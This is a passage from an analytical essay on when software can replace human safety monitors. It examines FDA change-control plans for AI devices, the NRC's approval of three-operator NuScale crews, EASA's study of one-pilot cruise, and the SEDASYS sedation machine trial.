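If the study is treated as a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, it shows a loss but doesn't show that the loss exceeds the margin. Sebin and Karaman Sebin still list deskilling among the long-term effects that researchers have hardly quantified. An approval body can't wait for that research, so it should require the employer to measure deskilling by giving former monitors the original baseline test at fixed intervals after the change. If their detection rate falls below the level that the replacement had to beat, going back to them would no longer restore the previous level of safety. The employer then has to retrain them or keep a group elsewhere that still does the work by hand.

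### Which changes need a new human test

An approval covers the arrangement that people tested. Some later changes leave it intact, and others create a new arrangement under the old name.

| Change | New test with people? |
|---|---|
| Software update that gives the same output on every stored event | No. Checking the stored events is enough |
| Update that changes which events the system flags, or how early or how often | Yes, concentrating on events where the old and new versions differ |
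| New site | Yes, with that site's staff, after shadow operation there |
| Fewer staff, or more units per person | Yes, including two failures at once |
| New display or alarm sound | Yes, for every task that uses it |
| Nothing changed on purpose | Seeded events on a fixed schedule |

An update belongs in the second row even if it only improves the software, because a new version can change what people miss, as in Strigini and colleagues' model. The last row is there because workplaces change even when the software doesn't. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a prediction model in use across the US veterans' health system whose false alarms increased over time, and an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

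Requiring a new application for each update would discourage manufacturers from fixing problems. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise some changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan, and in December 2024 the agency finalised guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes each planned modification, assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and includes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the new version against fixed criteria and releasing it. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application as long as it follows the protocol.

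A device modified under a plan must stay within its intended use. A manufacturer could therefore use a plan to retrain software that alerts a nurse, but almost certainly not to turn it into software that replaces the nurse. Another rule limits the gradual loss that can build up over successive approvals. A manufacturer that claims its new device is substantially equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, not with a version later modified under the plan.

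The protocol's weakness is that a retrained model can meet every criterion on stored cases while its alarms arrive later, or in a different pattern, than staff have learned to expect. For software that has taken over monitoring, the plan should state how large a change in output triggers a new test with people, for example a different output on more than 2% of the stored emergencies. The manufacturer should measure that change against the last version tested with people. Otherwise five updates that each alter 1% of the outputs could all go through without a new test, and staff would be working with a system that nobody had tested them on.

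## Nuclear control rooms: from six operators to three

In May 2021 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted a plan to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with three licensed operators. NuScale Power, the Oregon company that designed the reactors, had first tested a crew of six. The smaller crew also has no shift technical advisor, an engineering specialist the NRC had required at American nuclear plants since 1980. The software that took over part of the advisor's monitoring is conventional automation, not AI, but the NRC faced the same question of whether software could take over human safety monitoring. Most of the records are public.

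### An advisor who touches no controls

During the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the water that was cooling its core. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), an NRC staff paper for the agency's commissioners, describes the requirement that followed. By 1 January 1980, every plant had to have a shift technical advisor on duty with a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor reported to the shift supervisor but could not operate controls or command the crew, so the advisor's only job during an emergency was to understand what was happening.

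The NRC meant the advisor's post as a stopgap. Its 1980 guidance said that plants might drop the post once senior operators had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays, but the agency never said how much better. Both improved, and in 1985 the commissioners let plants give the role to one of the licensed senior operators, an arrangement they said they preferred. This made the advisor less independent, because an operator who holds both posts advises a crew he belongs to. Even so, the commissioners called the advisor a "worthwhile addition" in 1989, and NRC staff still saw a need for one in 1993. In 2021 every operating American power reactor had an advisor on shift, either as a separate person or in the combined role.

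When something goes wrong, the advisor's main task is to track the critical safety functions, such as cooling the core, usually by combining information from several indicators. At many plants the advisor also independently checks whether safety equipment still counts as working and whether an event requires an emergency declaration.

### Twelve reactors in one room

The American staffing rule was not written for plants like NuScale's. It requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, so NuScale would need up to 12, and its table of minimum crews does not cover more than two reactors run from one control room. NuScale first proposed a crew of six: a shift manager, a control room supervisor and a technical advisor, all with senior licences, plus three reactor operators. After that crew passed its test, the company cut the number to three. One senior operator would be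 both manager and supervisor, and two others would work the controls, at least one of them also with a senior licence.

NRC reviewers followed the 2005 guidance on staffing exemptions. They started from the concept of operations, which describes who is on shift, what each person does, and how control passes between people and automation. They looked for the conditions that would strain the crew most and checked the task analysis against the reduced crew. Then they examined the results of a test meant to show that the staffing plan works. NuScale Power (2021) published the resulting file, which contains the NRC's safety evaluation, the company's staffing report and its answers to 15 questions from the agency, with some details blacked out as trade secrets.

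### Two tests and a rehearsal

NuScale ran the first test in its control room simulator over two weeks in August 2016, and NRC staff audited one of those weeks, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The scenarios had three themes. In one, several safety systems failed and the crew had to add water to save the core. Another disrupted several modules (NuScale's word for its reactors) at once, and the third involved a large failure of the automation that runs the plant.

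For the three-person crew, NuScale wrote new scenarios on the same themes, in case participants had seen the old ones. A computer picked demanding tasks at random, and the designers built the scenarios around them and added automation failures. To put the crew under stress, they made one scenario end in core damage whatever the crew did. Another combined a serious event on one module with further problems on a second. In the third, a single event hit every module and the crew had to shut down the affected ones by hand.

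Before the new test, NuScale also had the new crews rehearse the 2016 scenarios. The rehearsal did not count as official validation, but those scenarios are the only ones that both six-person and three-person crews faced.

| | Test, August 2016 | Rehearsal, 2019 | Test, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Six, including the advisor | Three, no advisor | Three, no advisor |
| Runs | Two crews, three scenarios each | Two crews, the 2016 scenarios | The same two crews, three new scenarios |
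| Observers | Licensed operators and human-factors engineers | Test leader only | Operations, management and human-factors staff, with an independent observer added |
| Minutes taken to add water (56 allowed) | 12 and 14 | 10 and 15 | Within the limit |
| Average situation awareness score | 93% | 93% | 97% |

Elsewhere, the staffing report gives the crew about 90 minutes from the start of the accident to add the water, not 56. With either limit, every crew had plenty of time left.

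### Who took part

NuScale drew the six participants for 2019 from a group that had taken part in a larger validation of the control room the year before. For that validation it had hired 22 operators, including recent graduates and people who had run reactors in the navy or at commercial plants. Three of the six were NuScale employees who were available, and two were outsiders who lived nearby. The company picked the last from the few people left, partly to vary the ages and backgrounds. It told the NRC that it had not considered anyone's 2018 performance when choosing the six.

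Choosing participants by convenience is better than choosing the best performers, and the NRC was satisfied with the mix. But half of the participants worked for the applicant. NuScale says that none of them had worked on the control room's human factors or had access to the new scenarios, which addresses the risk of leaked information but not their interest in the outcome. The observers had a similar problem. The independent observer had no responsibility for the design, but the NRC accepted a team that mixed such observers with members of the design team, a looser separation than its own guide asks for.

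All six participants had already completed 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours in the simulator. NuScale added four hours of refresher classes and 30 hours of simulator practice. NRC staff found that 3 of the 20 events in the test had also come up in practice. This small overlap probably made little difference. The participants' experience of being tested matters more, because after two months of validation runs in 2018 they would have expected trouble in any session.

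### What the results can support

Both crews finished every time-limited task on time. The only task left unfinished was an administrative one with no deadline, which one crew dropped to deal with an upset. The NRC considered that reasonable. Average scores on the NASA workload index ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100 across the three positions. The highest single score was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the unwinnable scenario. Awareness scores ranged from 90% to 100%.

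The scores were so close to the top that the test could hardly have distinguished an ample crew from a barely sufficient one. The workload figures also point to a risk the test did not cover. The most demanding scenarios the designers could devise produced average workload scores of 10 to 28, so these operators will have very little to do on an ordinary night. NuScale was looking for overload, and its published plan does not describe a long, quiet watch that ends in a fault.

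NuScale did not test the smallest crew that its plan allows. Two of the three operators must always be in the control room, but the third may be anywhere on site. The crew may also fall below three for up to two hours when somebody is unexpectedly absent. In every run, all three were in the room from the start. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that starting with one person outside would mostly have tested whether the others could call him back. The NRC accepted that because the two people left in the room could carry out the few actions that matter. The NRC is probably right about the actions, but somebody also has to notice and interpret the problem, and two people are less likely than three to correct each other's mistakes.

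The 2019 test had no comparison group, so it can't have shown equivalence, although NuScale Power claims that it demonstrated an "equivalent and effective level of plant safety monitoring". The rehearsal does provide a comparison, and the times and awareness scores are close, but it had only two crews on each side. Everybody in the 2016 crews had held an operator's licence at a nuclear facility, while some of the 2019 participants may have had no plant experience, which makes the later result a little more impressive. But nobody tested a crew from an existing plant, so there is no human baseline for the protection that the staffing rule gives today.

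### Who inherited the advisor's work

NuScale listed 32 tasks for the advisor in the six-person crew. It split some, deleted others as duplicates or obsolete, and gave each of the resulting 27 a new owner.

- The control room supervisor kept 17 oversight tasks that the advisor had shared.
- The shift manager, who in a crew of three is the same person, took on eight tasks from the emergency plan, with help from the plant's emergency organisation.
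- Two administrative notifications also went to the manager, who can put them off.

This is close to the duty list recommended for any monitor whose job is about to be eliminated, and it is more than most applicants would provide voluntarily. Its weakness is in the 17 shared tasks. As NuScale reasoned, removing the advisor adds nothing to the supervisor's workload, since the supervisor already had those tasks. But it leaves one person watching for what two people used to watch for, so the plant misses any sign that the supervisor overlooks and the advisor would have caught.

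NRC reviewers saw part of this problem. They pointed out that a person who is both manager and supervisor cannot advise himself, and that the control room software offered no recommendations comparable to a trained colleague's. NuScale answered that the second senior operator has the same training and enough time to check the supervisor's judgement. When the reviewers watched recordings of the 2019 runs, they found that this operator was free to help. But the original advisor had no controls to work and could stand back, while the second senior operator works the controls and follows the event with everyone else. If the crew has misread the plant, that operator may well have misread it too.

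The software took over the rest. At a conventional plant, the advisor has to work out the state of each safety function from scattered readings. At NuScale, the system monitors the functions continuously, shows their state at a glance, and directs operators to the procedure for restoring any that fails. It also prompts them when they may need to declare an emergency. The NRC staff judged the displays and alarms an acceptable alternative to a dedicated advisor for this task. That seems fair for tracking a known set of functions, which software may well do better than a person. It is less clear that software can replace someone who questions whether its displays are right.

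The reviewers also asked whether it mattered that nobody on shift would need a technical degree. NuScale said there was "no impact". The NRC agreed that the advisor position could be eliminated, but added that better operator training alone would not have justified eliminating it.

### Why the NRC accepted six runs

Six runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 39%, as explained under sample size. That figure treats the runs as independent, but the same two crews did all six. If the two crews are the independent units, the test rules out only failure rates above about 78%. The NRC would have had no basis for approving the plan if the runs had been its main evidence.

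Its main evidence was the reactor's design. For the accidents that NuScale's design has to withstand, known as design-basis events, the safety analysis does not rely on any operator action. Automatic actions put each module in a safe state for at least 72 hours, even with assumed failures. Beyond those accidents, the risk analysis found only two important human actions, which matter when several safety systems fail together. One licensed operator can do either of them from the control room and has a lot of time to do it. Besides the staffing tests, NRC staff had watched operators do them in the 2018 validation.

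Suppose, using invented numbers, that a module needs an operator's help once in a million years, and that the crew fails 78% of the time when it does, the highest failure rate the test doesn't rule out. Operator failure would cause a serious accident about once in 1.3 million years of operation. In a plant that needs its operators once in 100 years, the same failure rate would cause one about every 130 years. Six runs can be enough for the module because it so rarely needs its operators.

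NuScale could not have closed the gap by testing more crews either. All 22 operators from 2018 would have made seven crews of three, and seven crews without a failure would still rule out only failure rates above 35%. Changing the runs it did would have been easier. One operator could have started outside the room, and one session could have lasted all night. A safety display could have kept showing normal values while a module leaked, though so much of the scenarios is redacted that outsiders can't tell whether one did.

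The argument has two weak points. The estimate that dangerous events are rare comes from a risk analysis of a plant that nobody had built, and any kind of accident missing from that analysis would be missing from the scenarios too. The staffing case also focuses on what operators must do and barely covers what they might do wrong. At Three Mile Island, the crew made matters worse by intervening. A reactor that needs no help is safer when operators fail to act, but it isn't necessarily as safe when they intervene wrongly.

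### Conditions the next owner has to meet

The NRC approved the plan only for plants that share the features on which the argument depends:

- The safety analysis credits no operator action in design-basis events.
- There are only two important human actions, easy to recognise, and one licensed operator can complete each from the control room.
- The control room keeps its safety-function displays, its tiered alarms with linked procedures, and its trend monitoring across modules.
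- Operators are trained in the relevant physics and engineering, in limiting core damage, and on their own plant.

An owner must also assess any departure from the staffing assumptions in the tests. These are that the crew does not direct refuelling or serve in the fire brigade, that a separate centre helps manage work, and that an extra person without a licence handles calls to outside agencies in an emergency. The NRC insisted on the extra person because its staff had seen the supervisor busy on the telephone in some recordings while the others ran the plant.

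An inspector can check nearly all of these conditions, which cover the changes most likely to invalidate the approval. For example, if a redesign made operators responsible for a third important action, the plan would no longer apply without a new evaluation. But no one is required to check whether crews at a working plant detect faults as well as the simulator crews did.

### The advisory committee's cautions

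The NRC's standing committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, supported the plan in its letter *NuScale Topical Report* (2021). The committee gave much the same reasons as the staff and added that operators can trip a module and leave it to cool passively with little effort. It also called the plan a "major departure" from decades of practice that could set a strong precedent.

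It recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the minimum crew during the first start-up and the rise to full power, until people have experience running several modules together. It also warned that operators may become over-confident in the computer-driven interface, and said training should include drills with "more confusing partial failures" as well as complete ones.

The NRC issued its final evaluation five days after the letter, and neither suggestion is among the conditions. The NRC should have included both, since over-confident operators are the least likely to question a display that is wrong about one module out of 12. The extra engineer would also have made it easy to measure how much an independent advisor still adds. If the engineer had logged every problem that he or she noticed before the crew did, the owner would have had an answer within months.

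One member, Dennis Bley, agreed with the committee's conclusion but wrote a separate paper on the value of an independent advisor. *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor* describes his support as "narrow agreement" that covers only the systems and practices planned for NuScale. The NRC staff were more open to crews without an advisor at other plants. They expect other companies to request such crews, and intend to judge each request by similar criteria, including the plant design, the displays, the task analysis and tests with operators.

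### A larger reactor and a looser rule

The simulator in these tests represented 50-megawatt modules. NuScale has since raised the output to 77 megawatts per module, and its newer design, the US460, has six of these modules. More power usually means more heat to remove after a shutdown, so the time margins from 2019 can't be assumed to apply. While reviewing the staffing plan, the NRC already considered a smaller increase, to 60 megawatts, and relied on the conditions to identify any new operator action the increase might require.

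The NRC's evaluation of the US460 control room, *Human Factors Engineering*, accepts the design process but notes that the design was unfinished. It treats the staffing analysis as complete. But the task analysis, which is supposed to show how many people the work needs, was still only a plan with results to follow, so the staffing level presumably relies heavily on the earlier design.

The US460 control room also has yet to undergo full validation with operators. A plant's owner has to complete it before loading fuel, and the plant passes if crews meet the criteria at the first attempt "or upon remediation of failures". The second route is sensible if new crews face new scenarios after each repair, since validation is meant to find and fix faults. The timing is more worrying, because by then the owner will have built the control room and planned its workforce, and will not welcome evidence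 that the plant needs another operator.

NuScale's plan also falls under the older licensing system, in which an owner has to request an exemption from the staffing table and can use the company's report as the technical basis. The newer Part 53 rules drop the comparison with that table, so a smaller crew no longer needs an exemption. A company with a passively safe reactor could therefore make NuScale's argument without explaining why three people are as good as the number in the table.

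Part 53 changes the standard less than it seems to. Under the 2005 guidance, the standard was safety comparable to the existing rule, but in its final finding on NuScale the NRC judged three operators "adequate to ensure safe operation of the plant". That is close to the Part 53 question of whether the crew can keep the safety functions working. The risk is that reviewers come to regard two crews and three scenarios as the usual amount of evidence, even for reactors that depend more on their operators.

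### The same argument without passive safety

If the owner of a large existing reactor cited NuScale as a precedent for replacing its shift technical advisor with monitoring software, the method of listing the advisor's tasks and reassigning each one would apply unchanged. The argument for letting software track the safety functions would also apply, though a large reactor has more of them to track. The owner would also have to test the crew both when the software works and when it is wrong.

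The second senior operator would be a weaker substitute in a large reactor. At NuScale that person had time to spare because the plant stayed safe without operator action. Operators of a large reactor have to act during some design-basis accidents, and the colleague who is meant to check the supervisor's diagnosis may be busy acting on it. Telephoning an off-duty engineer works if the plant can go three days without operator action, but is of little use if it can go only 20 minutes. The crew also could not postpone the tasks that a NuScale crew may.

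The case for removing the advisor would then rest on the six clean runs, which can't support it as the reactor did at NuScale. The owner would need to run crews with and without the advisor through the same misleading faults, such as a ruptured steam generator tube with failed radiation monitors, and show that the crews without an advisor recover as often. With a five-point margin and ten events per crew, the earlier example needed 216 crews, more than any single plant could supply, but several plants could pool their crews for a joint trial. Without such a trial, the owner could use the software to assist the advisor, but would have no good evidence for removing the advisor.

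## Airliner cockpits: one pilot instead of two in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider a smaller crew on long flights. Under their proposal, extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies part of the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights now often carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. With eMCO, two pilots could cover some of those flights.

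The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paid the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study the idea. Their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that a level of safety equivalent to today's two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated".

Single-pilot flight is a more radical idea because nobody else on board could take over. European rules already allow it in some small jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525, partly because a crash would kill fewer people. A companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft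 every time. Accident records probably omit lone pilots who felt ill and landed safely, so the charter figures exaggerate the danger, but the 51 recoveries show the value of a second pilot, who under eMCO would still be on board but asleep.

### What the second pilot watches

In normal cruise, one pilot flies and the other monitors the aircraft and the first pilot's actions and health. The table lists those duties, the substitutes that manufacturers or researchers have suggested, and the objections in the final report.

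| Second pilot's duty | Suggested substitute during the solo period | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a colleague is ill, drowsy or confused | Cameras and other sensors, a button to press at intervals, visits from cabin crew | Slower or less accurate than a colleague, especially for partial incapacitation |
| Check the colleague's decisions and actions | Software for predictable tasks; otherwise the pilot checks his or her own work | Software cannot check every decision, and people overlook their own mistakes |
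| Share the work when something fails | Autopilot, prompted procedures, automatic landing calculations | The pilot flying must still diagnose and decide alone |
| Take over at once | A sleeping pilot whom the first pilot or an alarm wakes | Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes |

One pilot already monitors the flight alone while the other naps in the seat or uses the toilet. A nap may last up to 45 minutes, and the pilot then has to wait 20 minutes before taking control. Manufacturers could fairly ask EASA to count these periods in the human baseline. With one pilot in cruise, though, the solo period would be much longer, at 120 to 150 minutes, and the resting pilot might be outside the cockpit.

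The long period also creates problems. The pilot flying has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask within that time, and Rutten and colleagues doubt this is feasible.

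### How much of the study involved pilots

The researchers described how a normal crew handles 25 situations, including radio calls, an unexpected change of speed, bad weather and a hijacking. They then worked through each one with one pilot on duty and the other asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator trials. The final report gives no overall accident rate for either arrangement.

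It cites results from the trials in 11 of the 25 situations. Its analysis of the other 14, including fuel leaks, loss of cabin pressure and every unplanned change of speed, height or heading, rests on published research and expert reasoning. Often the reasoning is that a lone pilot would have nobody to cross-check their actions, so equivalent safety would need a system or procedure to do it. This is a sound way to find hazards, but it can't show how often a lone pilot would make a mistake that a colleague would have caught.

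### The first trial: nine crews and a choice of airports

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a September 2024 trial in which nine crews flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each time, a captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. The captains waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping, and everyone knew the rest would be cut short. The trial's rules allowed a returning captain only to watch and be briefed until 15 minutes after the wake-up call.

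In one scenario, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, recovered and then had a heart attack, while weather closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. The rules did not say when to call the captain back. Four pilots called after the first or second report from the cabin, and the other five waited for the fourth, when the doctor on board asked for an immediate landing.

One of the five chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. The crew caught the error when the captain returned and they worked through the decision together. Another crew's captain also chose Lisbon at first, having missed the same notice. Rutten and colleagues treat the lone pilot's error as a sign of how vulnerable solo decisions are. One error in nine is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 48%. No crew flew the scenario with two pilots in the cockpit throughout, so the trial cannot show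 how often a normal crew would make the same mistake.

In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second lost fluid as the captain returned to the cockpit. The first warning was on the list of reasons to end the rest period, and all nine pilots called the captain within about four minutes. A clear rule worked better than judgement in this case, although it is harder to write one for a passenger's illness.

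The pilots flying also rated their mental demand from 0 to 10. The table shows the median ratings.

| Scenario | Alone or with the captain only observing | With the captain back at work |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Hydraulic failures | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Individual ratings varied widely around the medians. While handling the hydraulic failures without the captain's help, two pilots gave the maximum rating of 10 and two gave 0. The ratings for the sick passenger also depended on how early each pilot called for help, since those who called early could share more of the work.

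In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the 15-minute rule by joining in early, for instance by entering data or helping to choose an airport. Several pilots thought it unrealistic to expect the person in command to sit and watch an emergency. The captains had not been asleep, so grogginess did not hold them back. Captains who had just woken might be more cautious, or they might intervene anyway and make mistakes, and the trial cannot show which.

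### The second trial: five crews and an engine fire

The other trial, at the German centre's Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, involved sleeping pilots. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, which was for ten crews to fly twice each, once with a full rest period and once with an interrupted one. After ten months of recruiting, only five crews had taken part, and each had flown only once. The researchers covered travel but did not pay pilots for taking part, whereas the Munich trial paid each pilot €500.

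The crews arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. Each captain flew alone from 6.30 while the first officer slept in the next seat. Two crews completed the planned two-and-a-half-hour rest, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes later. For the other three crews, air traffic control announced 67 minutes into the rest that the destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

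Facial electrodes showed that the two sleepers who had the full period slept for 99 minutes on average. Recordings from two of the interrupted pilots showed 38 minutes of sleep, and the fire started about four minutes after they woke.

The crews whose rest was interrupted pushed the engine's fire button after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9 for the others, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes instead of 1.0. They took much longer to clear the warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, mostly because of one crew, but the researchers say clearing it isn't urgent. In one of the three crews, the woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

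This is far too little evidence to show that sleep inertia is harmless. Comparing three crews with two cannot establish equivalence, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Their main measure was speed, which they say sleep inertia generally affects less than accuracy. The interrupted pilots woke from light sleep in the morning, when grogginess is probably milder than after deep sleep at night. Their captains had been awake and alone for over an hour, and one admitted slowing down to give his colleague time to wake up.

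More worryingly, four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Ninety minutes into the full rest period, the two captains still flying alone averaged 8.5 on a nine-point sleepiness scale. Early rising and a ban on coffee and food probably made them sleepier, and there was no normal two-pilot crew for comparison, so it is unclear how much being alone added. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (Marsman, Karwal and Simons, 2024), a review of earlier research, also found little evidence about the effect of long periods alone in a cockpit.

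### Detecting a pilot who is no longer fit to fly

Neither trial simulated the incapacitation of the pilot flying, although that risk is one of the main reasons for the verdict. The evidence on it comes from older research and the survey. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues use that average as the target for any detection system.

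Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, as they may now when a pilot naps. A pilot who fell ill at a random moment would then wait 7.5 minutes on average for the next visit, five times as long as the 1971 average. Cabin crew might also miss mild confusion, and cargo flights often have none on board. Software that checks for illogical inputs is of little use during cruise, when the pilot may not touch anything for long periods.

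The survey suggests that subtle problems are common. Rutten and colleagues report that pilots said they noticed one in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, one would occur in about one of every 200 solo periods of two and a half hours. The true rate could be lower, because the survey didn't define "subtle", its respondents may have remembered bad flights best, and the figure includes extreme tiredness. It could also be higher, because the figure counts only problems that colleagues noticed. Even if the true rate is a tenth of this, an airline flying 100 solo periods a day would have about one case every 20 days, with no second pilot there to notice it.

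### Why "not demonstrated" does not mean "less safe"

The burden of proof was on the manufacturers, but they gave the researchers no details of the systems they plan to install. Rutten and colleagues therefore could not estimate how well those systems would detect a sick pilot or help a pilot who had just woken catch up on the state of the flight. They judged the concept using the technology they could examine, so better cockpit systems could change the result.

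The two trials could not show that eMCO is less safe, because they had no normal crews to compare with on measures such as missed failures. Both also ended too soon to measure whether the extra sleep leaves pilots less tired overall, a benefit that might matter most at landing, hours after the solo period.

The verdict is stronger on some points than on others. The researchers expect crews to detect incapacitation later under eMCO, and they found no replacement for cross-checking. On both points they judge that a protection would get worse, not just that data are missing. On sleep inertia, they mostly ask for clearer rules about what a newly woken pilot may do.

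### A cockpit has nowhere to rest

Unlike NuScale's reactor, an airliner cannot shut down and stay safe for days without human action. The autopilot can hold course and height for a while, but the aircraft keeps burning fuel, and somebody has to choose an airport and land. A failure that needs a pilot's attention may also disconnect the autopilot or force a descent.

The final report therefore calls for an aircraft that stays under control from when the pilot flying collapses until the other pilot takes over. The extra time helps only if the other pilot can wake up and reach the controls. In a fire, a loss of cabin pressure or a sudden change of speed, the lone pilot has to act before the other can help. Aircraft that could choose an airport and land with nobody at the controls would be more like the reactor, but a landing is much harder to automate than a shutdown.

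### Manufacturers, pilots and the next rule

Manufacturers argue that today's highly automated cockpits already make long solo periods possible. They also see eMCO, combined with new systems, procedures and training, as a step towards more autonomous flight that could lead to single-pilot operations. The study's consultation group included Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, as well as two pilots' groups, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations.

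The subject became sensitive enough to limit how the researchers could talk about it. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes growing attention from unions and professional associations, and rising criticism of the concept. EASA asked the team to stop updating its website, and the team dropped its plans for a LinkedIn account and conference talks. Attendance at the third workshop was below target.

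Almost all the pilots in the Munich trial objected to losing a colleague's monitoring and cross-checks. Pilots in the Braunschweig trial worried that junior officers would learn less from experienced captains, and most thought two and a half hours alone was too long. Monitors whose jobs are at stake may overstate the risks, but these objections match the hazards the researchers found independently.

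Pilots also described pressure not to wake a sleeping colleague, and one said it was the main reason for delaying. If a flight's schedule relies on both pilots getting their sleep, waking one could force the flight to divert later because the crew has run out of permitted hours. The economic case depends on such schedules. Rutten and colleagues, who assumed that duty limits would stay as they are, expected no savings for airlines.

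Their requirements for an eMCO cockpit include:

- detection of full and partial incapacitation about as quickly as a fellow pilot manages it
- an autopilot that still works after a system failure
- prompts that guide a lone pilot through failure procedures, with landing calculations filled in automatically
- a summary of what happened during the rest period, for the pilot who has just woken
- diversion plans that the crew prepares before departure.

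These are the researchers' recommendations, and EASA is not bound by them. The agency commissioned the work to inform its rulemaking on eMCO.

### What evidence could change the verdict

The manufacturers would first have to hand over the actual systems for testing. To test detection, an instructor could play the pilot flying and gradually become confused or unresponsive, sometimes in front of a second pilot and sometimes in front of the sensors alone. Investigators would compare how many cases the second pilots and the sensors detected, and how soon. Acting illness doesn't produce the real changes in heart rate or skin colour, so investigators would also need recordings of pilots who are actually drowsy.

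False alarms need a strict limit because they wake the resting pilot. If a system checks the flying pilot once a minute and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of checks, it has a 53% chance of waking the resting pilot at least once in 150 minutes. To disturb fewer than one rest period in 100, it would have to raise a false alarm in no more than about one check in 15,000.

The larger trial would compare eMCO with today's long-haul crews, including the extra pilots they carry, on the same night flights. Pilots would actually sleep, and some failures would begin just after a crewmate had woken them from deep sleep. The trial would continue to landing to measure whether the rest helped. It would record which errors crews caught under each arrangement and how fast they reacted. The two existing trials together used 14 crews, far fewer than the 216 in the earlier sample-size example. Testing that many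 would be a large project for any one manufacturer, but airlines employ far more crews than nuclear plants do and already bring them into simulators for recurrent training.

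## Hospitals: sedation monitoring and breast-screening readers

Airlines and nuclear plants stage emergencies in simulators because real ones are too rare and too deadly to compare. Hospitals treat enough patients to run outcome trials, in which investigators can randomly assign some patients to the present monitors and others to the replacement arrangement, then count missed cancers or deaths.

A usability test with 15 nurses can show whether they find the right button, and a simulator can show whether they notice a scripted emergency. An outcome trial also counts harm that nobody thought to script, and it runs under normal workloads, with emergencies as rare as usual. But it puts real patients at risk, so simulator testing still has to come first. The trial also measures the combined effect of all the changes, so it may reveal little about which one helped or hurt.

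### A machine that gave the sedative and watched the patient

Doctors who look into the bowel or stomach with a camera usually sedate the patient. In the United States, either a nurse gives a sedative and an opioid under the doctor's direction, or an anaesthesia specialist gives propofol. Propofol acts fast, but slightly too much can sedate a patient more deeply than intended and stop their breathing.

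SEDASYS, a machine from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon, let the doctor's own team give propofol without the specialist. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how it worked. Sensors measured the patient's oxygen level, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. To check that the patient could still respond, the machine played a sound or vibrated a handset and waited for him to squeeze the handset. If his oxygen level fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug, then resumed at a lower rate once he recovered. If he stopped breathing, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

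An anaesthetist sets the dose, watches the patient and rescues him if something goes wrong. The machine took over much of the dosing and watching, but it could not open a blocked airway. It also kept giving the drug when blood pressure fell dangerously, because stopping might be the wrong response, so the doctor had to decide what to do during the procedure. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a review article, notes that the machine's sensors matched the monitoring standards of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, so they were not the weak point.

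### What the sedation trial compared

Ethicon's main trial randomly assigned 1,000 adults at eight American centres to SEDASYS or the centre's usual sedation. NEJM Clinician describes it as industry-funded and open-label, meaning that staff knew which method they were using. The main measure combined how far a patient's oxygen level fell below a limit with how long it stayed there, so 12 seconds at two percentage points below the limit scored 24. The SEDASYS group scored 23.6 and the usual-care group 88.0, a statistically significant difference. SEDASYS patients also recovered faster. Adverse events occurred in 5.8% of them and 8.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

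These are good results, but the comparison group did not have anaesthetists. Its patients received a sedative and an opioid, the combination that a nurse normally gives under the doctor's direction. The machine added monitoring for clinics that worked this way, but it removed a human monitor from clinics where an anaesthetist gave propofol, and the trial could not measure the effect of that loss. The machine's patients also received a different drug, propofol, so some of the advantage may have come from the drug rather than the monitoring.

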